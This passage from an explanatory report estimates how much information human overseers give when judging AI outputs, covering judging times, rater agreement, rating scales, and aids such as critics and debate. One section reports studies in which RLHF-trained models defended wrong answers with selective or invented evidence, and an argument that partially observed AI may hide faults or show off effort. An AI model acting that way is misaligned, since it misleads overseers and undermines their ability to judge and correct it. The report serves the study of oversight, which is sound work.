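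The main published objection comes from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. According to Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, they accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought, but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they believe carries most of a person's information. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight". *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* argues that the estimates can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain, because they all come from people acting through their own bodies on fixed tasks.

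Choosing between two answers is a deliberate act, so the objection about movement hardly affects overseers. If there is a faster internal stream, a better interface might extract more information from an overseer's reading than a click does, but nobody has measured such a stream.

Overseers supply far less than 10 bits a second. A choice between two options supplies at most 1 bit, and a long comparison takes 419 seconds. At 10 bits a second, a person could express 4,190 bits in that time.

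### Reading in and giving out

Xie and Alanwar cite an average reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction. At that speed, an overseer could read about 1,660 words in 419 seconds. With five characters a word and 1 bit a character, as in the typist calculation, the overseer would read about 8,300 bits to make a judgement that supplies at most one bit.

Bandwidth can refer to the information an overseer receives or the information they supply. In discussions of iterated distillation and amplification, it refers to the information received. In this proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a person answers hard questions by delegating parts of them to AI assistants, and a new AI then learns to imitate the whole arrangement. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day and can read whatever fits into that time. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a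 limited set, to keep out messages that could mislead or manipulate them. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and that a set of 10³⁰ would probably not be. Those sizes correspond to about 27 and 100 bits, or roughly 10 and 38 words of English.

Both overseers could give a verdict of the same size. If they were equally accurate, the low-bandwidth overseer would have a much higher Wolpaw rate because of having less to read. But even a short chatbot answer won't fit in 10 words, so the comparison only makes sense if someone has first broken the task into very small questions.

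Breaking a task into small pieces means each judgement takes less time, but someone still has to judge how the pieces fit together. *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) analyses an AI that can get human feedback only on outputs below a certain size. It shows that if the feedback consists of comparisons, the AI needs judgements at both the low level and the high level of the task.

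### Response time as a signal

Even a comparison with nothing to read takes a second or two. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew exactly which bar was closer and by how much. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference in closeness was largest.

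Each choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, roughly what the Wolpaw formula gives for a two-way choice at 82% accuracy, but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, because choices tended to be quicker when the difference was large. The Wolpaw formula leaves out this information and counts response time only as a limit on how many choices fit in an hour.

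A reward model has to learn how much better one answer is than another, as well as which is better, but a single choice doesn't show whether the winner was slightly or vastly better. Xing notes that annotation platforms typically already record response times and could release them.

Whether the result would carry over to written answers is less clear. Judging angles is a perceptual task, whereas an overseer comparing written answers may be slow simply because they are long. A developer would first have to adjust response times for answer length and for differences between readers. Subtle faults are a worse problem, because an overseer who misses a serious error in a fluent answer may choose that answer quickly and confidently. The short response time would then make the wrong choice look easy.

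Eye movements might help reveal which option a person prefers. In Xing's data, each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it. For two otherwise evenly matched bars, that corresponds to a rise from 50% to about 71% in the chance of choosing it. Looking may influence the choice or reflect a preference that is already forming. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) applies the idea to chatbots, recording where users look and point about ten times a second while they read and judge answers. The software can collect these signals without asking users to do anything more. The instructions require users to spend at least 90 seconds on the conversation, so the total time is a poor guide to how long they would take without that minimum.

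### Measured judging times

The times below come from studies that asked people for different things, and some cover several judgements at once.

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Pick the tilted bar closer to a target angle | 1.4 to 2.2 seconds |
| Pick the better of two AI outputs, in a small trial | 45 seconds |
| Pick the better of two long answers about a document | 7 minutes |
| Check the errors an AI has flagged in a customer-service agent's record | 20 minutes per record |
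| Check the errors an AI has flagged in a data-science agent's record | 30 minutes per record |
| Compare pieces of professional work | over an hour |
| Annotate a software agent's record | about 2 hours per record |

A 2-hour judgement takes 3,600 times as long as a 2-second one. Raising an overseer's accuracy on a two-way choice from 75% to 100% multiplies the bits per judgement by only about five. The kind of material an overseer judges can therefore affect the bit rate far more than the overseer's skill.

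In *GDPval*, a test by OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts in 44 occupations to judge professional work such as slide decks, spreadsheets and design files. The experts saw the request and up to 17 reference files, ranked two or more pieces of work without being told who or what had made them, and wrote detailed reasons for their rankings. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so even a perfectly accurate choice between two pieces would supply less than 1 bit an hour.

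That was still quick compared with doing the work, which took a professional seven hours on average. But the test had 220 tasks, with nine comparisons per task for each AI model, or 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, grading one model would take about a year of full-time work. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader partly because expert grading is so expensive.

The figure of 45 seconds comes from *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), which compared three groups of five annotators. The group making a simple choice took 45.2 seconds per example, the group using a five-point scale took 52.8, and the group using the paper's own method took 38.1. Because the groups were small and made up of different people, these gaps may reflect who was in each group rather than the method. The figure is useful mainly as a rough estimate of how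 long an ordinary comparison takes.

The seven-minute comparisons in CH-Wang and colleagues' study were deliberately demanding. The researchers had an AI write difficult questions about reviews, news articles, encyclopedia pages and research papers, and annotators had to read two long answers to each. Once people have read an answer closely, saying what is wrong with it takes little extra time. In a fuller version of the task, the annotators also marked passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons. They marked about ten passages per pair of answers, and the whole task took 455 seconds, 9% longer than just choosing between the answers.

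The extra detail also seemed to help with training. CH-Wang and colleagues had a model rewrite the passages annotators disliked, one at a time, and trained on each improvement. The resulting model scored 169 rating points above one trained on the choices alone in a blend of head-to-head human judgements, which means it would win about 73% of direct comparisons. The margin is very uncertain because it comes from only 263 judgements spread over seven models, and some of the gain may have come from the rewriting model rather than the annotators.

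### Records too long to read

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, leave records much longer than a chatbot answer. The failed records in *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of AI search agents, averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At a typical three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 49,000 words, or nearly three and a half hours of reading at 238 words a minute. The researchers judged unaided reading "prohibitively slow" and had Claude Opus 4.6 mark likely errors first. Human annotators then checked every marked region against the record and could move, relabel or reject it.

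In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, reviewed errors that AI judges had flagged. They classed each flag as right, in the right place but badly explained, or one the judge should not have raised. This took about 20 minutes per customer-service record and 30 minutes per data-science record. A record can contain several flags, so the time per selection, T, may be much shorter. For instance, a 20-minute record with five flags would give a T of 4 minutes.

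Pisupati and colleagues cite about two hours for annotating the record of an agent's work on one problem from SWE-bench, a set of software problems that take an experienced engineer about an hour each. Following everything the agent did can therefore take longer than solving the problem oneself.

Pre-screening saves time partly because humans don't look for errors the AI missed. Pisupati and colleagues' annotators skipped any record without a flag, because reviewing it would have meant finding errors themselves, which was the original, slower task. They can identify an AI judge's false alarms, but a fault that every AI judge missed may never reach a human.

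## How often a human judgement is right

A speller test measures accuracy (P) by counting wrong letters, but an overseer's judgement usually has no answer key, since the developer wouldn't need to ask if anyone already knew which of two answers was better. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments at OpenAI, describes the task as choosing between two labels when a correct answer exists but nobody knows it. Developers must therefore estimate P indirectly, and different methods can give very different numbers of bits.

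### Substitutes for an answer key

Tests can check some human judgements. For example, a developer can run a program on test cases to see whether overseers who only read the code judged it correctly. Few tasks allow such a check, and Leike points out that nobody would want to find out by experiment whether an agent's actions harm someone.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had high-quality raters label 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini as accurate or inaccurate. They then recruited 475 people online, who researched the sentences on the web and rated about 25 an hour. These people's ratings matched the high-quality raters' labels 75.1% of the time.

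That figure depends partly on the scoring. Raters could choose among several verdicts, which the researchers reduced to two. They counted "can't confidently assess" as an error, so an admission of doubt lowers P as much as a confident mistake does.

The reference labels may also contain errors. If they are right 95% of the time and their errors are independent of the raters' errors, some correct ratings will look wrong, and a measured accuracy of 75.1% corresponds to a true accuracy of 77.9%. That raises the estimate from 0.19 to 0.24 bits per judgement. If raters and experts tend to make the same mistakes, the measured accuracy is too high instead.

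When no better-qualified person is available to check overseers' judgements, a developer can measure their accuracy by planting errors. Someone inserts a flaw into an AI's answer and records what it was. The altered version is almost certainly worse, however good the original was, so an overseer comparing the two should choose the original. The resulting P applies only to flaws like the planted ones, and Leike warns that natural-looking flaws are hard to make. A bug that a person adds in a few minutes may be easier to find than one caused by a model misunderstanding the problem.

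None of these methods works well for ordinary users, whom ChatGPT sometimes asks to choose between two answers to their own question, because OpenAI can't add test questions or make users repeat a choice. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more than half the time, while users who click at random will choose it half the time.

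We can't tell from a user's choices alone how attentive the user is and how much the models differ. If a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time, that model may be better on 60% of prompts and the user fully attentive, or it may be better on every prompt, with the user paying attention to only one in five and guessing on the rest. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of examples to find out how often the stronger model gives the better response.

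### From agreement to accuracy

Published figures for preference data are often for agreement, which only requires two people to label the same items. Converting agreement into accuracy takes some assumptions. Suppose two labellers both have accuracy P on every pair of answers, and one's errors are independent of the other's. They agree when both are right, which has probability P², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − P)², because with two options two wrong labels must match. Agreement is therefore

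A = P² + (1 − P)²,

and solving for P gives

P = (1 + √(2A − 1))/2.

If two labellers agree 73% of the time, the accuracy P of each is about 0.84 and each label carries 0.36 bits. Using 73% as the accuracy in the Wolpaw formula gives only 0.16 bits.

The 0.36 bits measure the information a label gives about the target, which is the answer that is really better, and this figure depends on the assumptions. The 0.16 bits measure the information a label gives about another labeller's choice, which it predicts with 73% accuracy. The 0.16 figure is also correct for the target in the special case where the other labeller is an expert who never errs.

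The rate at which two people agree sets an upper limit on their average accuracy, but no useful lower limit. When they disagree about a two-way choice, exactly one of them is wrong. Disagreement on 27% of pairs therefore means that at least 13.5% of their labels are wrong, so their average accuracy can't exceed 86.5%. Any number of the labels they agree on could also be wrong.

Converting the agreement rate between labellers into accuracy assumes that their errors are independent, so it overestimates accuracy when they tend to misjudge the same pairs. Two labellers who are each 75% accurate would agree 62.5% of the time if their errors were independent, but 73% of the time if their errors had a moderate correlation of 0.28. The conversion would then give an accuracy of 84%, or 0.36 bits per label, when the true accuracy is 75%, or 0.19 bits.

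Converting agreement to accuracy can give too high a figure even when no rater is biased. Suppose half the pairs are so easy that everyone gets them right and the other half are so hard that everyone guesses. Accuracy and agreement are then both 75%, but the formula converts 75% agreement to 85% accuracy. Some pairs are always harder than others, so the converted figure is best read as an optimistic estimate. Jain and colleagues' data are consistent with this. A majority vote among their raters, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time, while a majority vote among five independent raters with the same individual accuracy would be right about 90% of the time.

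### Agreement and accuracy in practice

People almost always agree when the question is narrow and factual. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, raters checked whether each piece of work met specific criteria, such as whether a calculated value was within a tolerance. Pairs of raters gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time.

People often disagree about overall quality. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people graded answers to business cases, and only 46.7% of pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

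Other studies correct agreement for chance, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) found that two experts judging emotional-support answers reached 0.80 on a quality called "soothe" but only 0.40 on "endorse" (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). The same expert can therefore be a good source of information on one question and a poor one on another. Using less skilled labellers lowers agreement further. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used texts from 14 research papers and found average agreement of 0.199 between crowd workers and human coders, compared with 0.329 between AI models and the same coders.

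One person's judgements can change over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, then repeated the choice three days later without seeing their first choice. They favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same", which the scale allowed. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better", but there were too few comparisons to be sure the difference is real. The target is the user's own preference, so no expert could supply an answer key.

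Each annotator in *SocialArena* (2026) chose from four labels. All three annotators agreed on 39.2% of items and two of the three agreed on another 52.5%, so any two annotators agreed 57% of the time on average. Two wrong labels can differ when there are four options, so the last term of the conversion becomes (1 − P)²/3.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites the older figures, which are 73% agreement for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and 76% for an earlier project on summaries. The table lists the newest figures first and converts each to bits, assuming the options are equally likely.

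| Judgement | Agreement | Accuracy if errors are independent | Bits at that accuracy | Bits if agreement is treated as accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same person's preference, three days apart (2026) | 68% | 80% | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| One of four labels (2026) | 57% | 74% | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| The more persuasive argument (2026) | 56% | 67% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| The better answer, InstructGPT (2022) | 73% | 84% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
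| The better summary (2020) | 76% | 86% | 0.42 | 0.20 |

The choice between the last two columns matters most when agreement is low. For persuasiveness, it changes the estimate more than eightfold.

The 71% agreement between expert graders in GDPval, who spent over an hour on each comparison, doesn't belong in this table. Patwardhan and colleagues gave half credit when one grader chose a tie and the other picked a winner, so a grader who answered "tie" every time would score at least 50% against anyone. They also found that agreement was highest for weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. Agreement measured on an old model may therefore overstate agreement on its successor.

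Directly measured accuracies tend to be lower than the 84% implied for InstructGPT, although the tasks differ. Jain and colleagues measured 75.1%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judging disputed factual claims were right 70.1% of the time, even after hearing AI systems argue both sides.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose a labeller always picks the longer answer, and the longer answer is better 65% of the time. The Wolpaw formula correctly gives 0.07 bits of information about quality per label. But a program that counts words would provide the same information, so the labeller adds nothing for a developer who already has word counts. A labeller with the same accuracy whose errors were unrelated to length would give that developer 0.06 additional bits per label.

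Converting agreement between people into an accuracy estimate can overstate their accuracy when they share a bias. Two people who always choose the longer answer agree every time, so the conversion gives them perfect accuracy and a full bit per label.

Random errors do much less damage to training than systematic ones. Shen and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in a random 30% of the comparisons used to train reward models, and the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. The swaps pulled the predicted preferences towards 50–50, but the better answer usually still scored higher. Errors that always favour longer answers don't cancel out, because a reward model can learn length as easily as it learns quality.

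Sometimes the person has no preference for the label to record. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for this in two public datasets of human feedback. One rater scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 out of 100 for harm and a reworded version at 0. Across prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points. If the target is the rater's own preference and the rater doesn't have one, P is undefined.

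These inconsistencies did not average out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the other half, and filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The flip also does not prove that the new verdicts are more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. But a developer who treats the errors as random would not expect the choice of raters to shift the average so much.

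A rater can be consistent but inaccurate. For example, a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developer meant "emotionally supportive", can give the same response the same rating every time and still be judging the wrong quality.

A person's state may also change during the work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful or distressing conditions could gradually change which answers people reward. If many labellers work under the same conditions, their preferences could drift together, and checks that measure agreement between labellers would miss the change. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of strain among annotators concerns people who label harmful content rather than people who compare chatbot answers.

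### Close pairs and hidden flaws

When overseers split evenly between two answers, the answers may be about equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that few people notice. Xing calls the first kind of pair "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". A standard reward model gives the two answers nearly equal scores in both cases. This is harmless when the answers are about equally good, but when one has a hidden flaw, it scores almost as high as the sound one.

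Xing's model separates the two with a number β for attention, which covers effort and skill as well. If Δ is how much better one answer really is, the log odds of choosing it are

log[P/(1 − P)] = η + βΔ,

where η is a pull towards one answer that has nothing to do with its quality, such as its position or format. A close pair has a small Δ, and a hidden flaw has a large Δ and a small β. The choices reveal only the sum η + βΔ, so collecting more of them can't show which case applies.

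When there is no such pull and βΔ is small, P is roughly 0.5 + βΔ/4. Attention therefore increases the margin over guessing in direct proportion. Putting this margin into the earlier approximation, B ≈ 2.9 × (P − 0.5)², gives

B ≈ 0.18 × (βΔ)².

Halving attention cuts the information in each label to a quarter, so with a tenth of the attention, it takes about a hundred times as many labels to establish which answer is better.

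People differ a great deal in how often they judge correctly, which a single estimate of P for a whole workforce does not show. In the experiment with tilted bars, Xing found that β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across the 25 participants. At the smallest difference between the bars, those values correspond to accuracies of 61% and 94%, or 0.04 and 0.66 bits per choice.

Uneven attention can also lead a reward model to rank answers in the wrong order, even when most people judge each pair correctly. Suppose answer A is best, B second and C worst. B's advantage over C is obvious, and 88% of people see it, but A's advantages over B and C are subtle, and only 60% see each one. If every pair is compared equally often, B wins more comparisons than A, and a standard reward model scores B highest.

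Xing found more circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, than chance would readily explain. No single set of scores can reproduce this pattern, but the best set lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison. Mixing votes from different people and on different prompts could also produce the pattern.

### When training makes judging harder

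An AI trained on human judgements may learn to produce the outputs that its judges get wrong, whereas the letters in a brain-computer interface speller don't change in response to the user's mistakes. For instance, if a reward model favours longer answers, the AI will learn to write them. Length then stops being a guide to quality, and the accuracy of the labeller who was right 65% of the time falls towards 50%.

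*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how RLHF changes people's accuracy in judging a model's outputs. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They used two reward models for the questions, and rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could measure accuracy directly.

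| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bits before | Bits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 57.1% | 41.5% | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Questions, general reward model | 59.2% | 51.8% | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Programs | 68.7% | 54.3% | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The accuracies are calculated from the published error rates, and the bits from the Wolpaw formula. In the first row, the bits rise after training only because accuracy has fallen below chance, so a developer who doesn't know to reverse the verdicts can't use them.

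Human judges approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, though correctness barely changed. The judges reported that the models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The models' programs were harder to read, and partly wrong programs could still pass the few simple tests that judges wrote.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious faults in this set-up. The software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. With a newer model, full passages and some other changes, training with the general reward model raised the share of correct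 answers from 49% to 72%. Chandna and his colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment, where shortened text was a smaller problem.

Human accuracy did fall on the outputs people saw, but the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary training would produce such outputs. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll still think the underlying risk is plausible, especially for future models.

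Human judgements may become less accurate during training even when the model is not rewarded for human approval. Leike describes training a model on school mathematics with a reward for correct answers rather than convincing ones. People had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and their accuracy fell as training went on. A reward for correct answers alone does not encourage solutions that are easy to follow.

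In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons compares an AI system that people can only partly observe to a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. The child can sweep the dirt under the sofa, or keep carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents see him working. Emmons and colleagues proved that if training finds the behaviour that looks best to people, and that behaviour isn't actually the best, the AI is doing at least one of these things. Hiding the dirt makes human judgements less accurate, while showing off the broom may make them more accurate but takes effort away from cleaning.

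### Help for the judge

Assistance can raise accuracy, but it usually takes time to read. Raising accuracy from 75% to 80% on a two-way choice increases the bits per judgement by 47%, so assistance that does this raises the bit rate only if it adds less than 47% to the time per judgement.

Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of help with fact-checking. Their AI system was right 87.7% of the time, much more often than people were, so they gave people only the 280 sentences on which it was least confident. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the remaining sentences gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. When people could also see the AI's search results and selected quotations, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. If people were still judging the same 280 sentences,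 their accuracy on those sentences must have risen to about 85%.

Showing the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence was less useful because people relied on it too much, including when it was wrong. Evidence without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This benefit disappeared as people got better at the task, and some of the other leading forms of help began to lower their accuracy. P measured with new raters may therefore be wrong for the same people a few weeks later.

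AI critics, which point out possible faults, have a mixed record. OpenAI trained one on code with planted bugs, and Leike reports that it missed far fewer of them than ChatGPT did. When people judged whether programs were correct by reading them, without running any code, they did better on average with the critic, but the difference could have been chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that critics also invent problems, which an overseer then has to spend time dismissing.

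Another approach is to make the output easier to check. In a second experiment that Leike describes, one model was trained to solve school mathematics problems correctly and another to solve them incorrectly, and both were trained to convince a small checking model that their solutions were right. Over successive rounds of training, people judged the solutions more accurately and in less time, and both changes increase the bit rate. However, the resulting solver performed much worse than the model did when trained for correctness alone.

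In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single AI adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used three-round debates in which neither side could concede. The result in its title suggests that weak AI models may be poor stand-ins for human judges in tests of such methods. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but all four worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger.

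Breaking a judgement into smaller questions can make each question easy to answer, as the 99.8% agreement in *MKA* suggests. But no group in that study judged the same work as a whole, so the figure doesn't measure how much decomposition helps. Graders may also choose different questions. The graders of the business cases each wrote their own list of criteria. The lists averaged 10.7 items, and any two differed in length by an average of 3.6 items. Two graders could apply their own lists without error and still give the same answer different scores.

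## What the choices are and what the learner already expects

An overseer choosing among N options supplies at most log₂ N bits per selection, even if they never make a mistake. The learner (the reward model or other AI that trains on the overseer's labels) gains less if it could already have guessed those labels.

| Feedback | Options | Most it can carry (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down, or a plain comparison | 2 | 1 |
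| Comparison that allows ties | 3 | 1.6 |
| Five-point rating | 5 | 2.3 |
| Seven-point rating | 7 | 2.8 |
| Ranking of four answers | 24 | 4.6 |
| Ranking of nine answers | 362,880 | 18.5 |
| Written answer or criticism | no fixed number | no fixed limit |

A ranking of nine answers has 9! = 362,880 options because every possible order counts as one. A developer can split the ranking into 36 comparisons, one for each pair, but these carry fewer than 36 bits in total. If an overseer ranks A above B and B above C, comparing A with C adds no information. A good sorting procedure can order nine items with at most 19 error-free comparisons.

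The Wolpaw formula handles rankings badly because it treats a nearly correct order the same as any other wrong order. Suppose an overseer ranks nine items, gets the whole order right 10% of the time, and otherwise swaps two neighbours, with each of the eight possible swaps equally likely. The formula gives 1.4 bits per ranking, but the mutual information is 15.3 bits.

Turning ratings into comparisons also loses information. Lambert describes a simple method that pairs the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a random lower-rated one. Five-point ratings of four answers can carry up to 9.3 bits, but a learner given only the winner of the resulting pair gets at most 1 bit.

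### More options, more mistakes

Adding options raises the maximum number of bits each selection can carry but usually makes selecting harder. McFarland and colleagues measured this trade-off by giving eight users of their cursor task two, three, four or five targets. Each target covered half of the screen's edge when there were two and a fifth of it when there were five. Every trial lasted 5.5 seconds. The table gives bits per minute, with averages calculated from the users' published rates.

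| Targets | Average of eight users | Fastest user | User who did best with two | User who did best with five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 17.1 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 15.9 | 6.0 | 8.4 |

Accuracy fell as the number of targets rose, but four targets gave six of the eight users their best rate. The fastest user had little room to improve with two targets, since perfect accuracy would have given only 10.9 bits a minute. The weakest user went from 0.7 bits a minute with two targets to 1.8 (standard error 0.6) with four, although McFarland and colleagues thought that extra targets were unlikely to help someone who struggled with two.

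Users also controlled their brain signals better as the targets shrank, at least down to the four-target size, so accuracy on the easy version did not reliably predict performance on a harder one. The same could be true of overseers, who might read more carefully if they had to say how much better an answer was.

Human perception also limits how much information a rating can carry. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments in which people identified a stimulus by giving it a number. Listeners never confused tones when there were only two or three, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. As the number of tones rose to 14, the information in their answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to telling six tones apart perfectly. Across all the kinds of stimulus in the review, the limit averaged 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories, and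 ranged from 1.6 bits for the curvature of a line to 3.9 bits for the position of a pointer.

Finer response scales didn't raise the limit. In one pointer-position experiment, people conveyed about 3.25 bits whether they could answer with any number from 0 to 100 or only with the positions used in the experiment. Miller says psychologists had long used seven-point rating scales on the intuition that finer ones add little. He says the results for tones support that intuition.

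People can convey more when a stimulus varies in several ways, but less than the sum of the separate limits. They conveyed 3.25 bits about the position of a point on a line and 4.6 bits about the position of a dot in a square, less than the 6.5 bits that two independent judgements would give. By analogy, an overseer who rates accuracy and tone separately should supply more information than one who gives a single overall rating, but not twice as much. Miller's limits are probably too high for ratings of AI outputs, because people may disagree about what "helpful" means, whereas a musical tone has a definite pitch.

 

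Comparisons don't require a stable scale. *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (2022) points out that people find it easier to compare two lengths than to rate them consistently on a scale without fixed units.

### Grades of preference

Many developers ask overseers how much better the preferred answer is, and this grade can make the choice more informative. Suppose an overseer says "much better" for half of all pairs and is right about 90% of them, and says "slightly better" for the other half and is right about 60% of them. Overall accuracy is 75%, which is worth 0.19 bits per comparison if the learner sees only the choices. If it also sees the grades, it gets 0.28 bits per comparison about which answer is better.

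Research on questionnaires suggests that a rating scale needs only about seven points. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (2000), 149 people rated shops and restaurants on scales with 2 to 11 points and one with 101. Scales with two to four points did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability and discrimination, and results on these measures improved up to about seven points. In *The effect of number of rating scale categories* (1985), Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer found that agreement between simulated raters also stopped improving substantially at seven points.

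In AI training, the first option added beyond two may help most. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used a strong reward model to simulate labels with two, three and five levels. A small reward model trained on each set scored 76.7%, 80.2% and 81.0% respectively on an unfamiliar benchmark. The simulation assumes that labels are right on average whichever scale people use, but real people differ in what they call "slightly better". Liu and colleagues suggest telling labelers that it means 75% of people would prefer that answer.

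Grades from real people can help too. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on human comparisons with seven levels. Using the levels cut errors on one benchmark from 433 to 282, compared with using only which answer people preferred.

The Wolpaw formula gives the wrong number of bits for such scales because errors cluster on neighbouring grades, much as they cluster on neighbouring letters in a speller. An overseer who gives an answer 5 out of 7 might give it 4 or 6 on another day, but rarely 1. Afsharrad and colleagues' model made similar errors when it predicted people's grades. It chose the exact level 29.7% of the time, came within one level 72.5% of the time and within two 92.9% of the time. If all seven levels were equally common, the formula would give 0.11 bits per prediction, but the true figure would be at least 0.25 because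 of how the errors cluster.

The discrepancy is even larger when the grades are off by a consistent amount. If an overseer's grades are always one level too high, the formula gives 0.22 bits because every grade is wrong, but a learner that knows the offset can recover nearly all the information.

Uneven use of the scale has the opposite effect. If half of all labels fall on the middle grade and the rest are spread evenly over the other six, a label on a seven-point scale can carry at most 2.3 bits instead of 2.8. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of 40,476 human comparisons, the multilingual labels cluster around "A = B".

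Agreement statistics give a rough estimate that accounts for near misses. Quadratic-weighted kappa (κ) penalizes small disagreements less than large ones and equals the correlation between two raters if their grades have the same average and spread. For two bell-shaped quantities with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²). If the raters' errors about a shared target are independent, each rater's squared correlation with the target is κ, so a grade carries −½ log₂(1 − κ) bits about the target. The table uses these formulas with kappas from HelpSteer3-Preference and from *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which covers the other two datasets.

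| Dataset | Kappa | Bits about another rater's grade | Bits about the target if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 0.890 | 1.13 | 1.59 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.389 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| MultiPref | 0.268 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The datasets are not directly comparable. For example, HelpSteer2's annotators scored each answer separately, and the grade is the difference between the two scores. Removing outlying labels before calculating agreement would also raise kappa.

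*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) puts a comparison with grades at about 1 to 2 bits. Nixon reasons that a five-point scale can carry 2.3 bits and that noise in human judgments reduces this, and calls the range a modelling assumption. Nixon describes 1 bit as a lower bound, but for a two-way choice it is the upper bound, and noise can reduce the information to zero. By the Wolpaw formula, an overseer would have to pick the exact grade out of five 75% of the time to supply 1 bit, and 96% to supply 2. Of the three datasets in the table, only HelpSteer3-Preference reaches Nixon's range.

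### Ties and "don't know"

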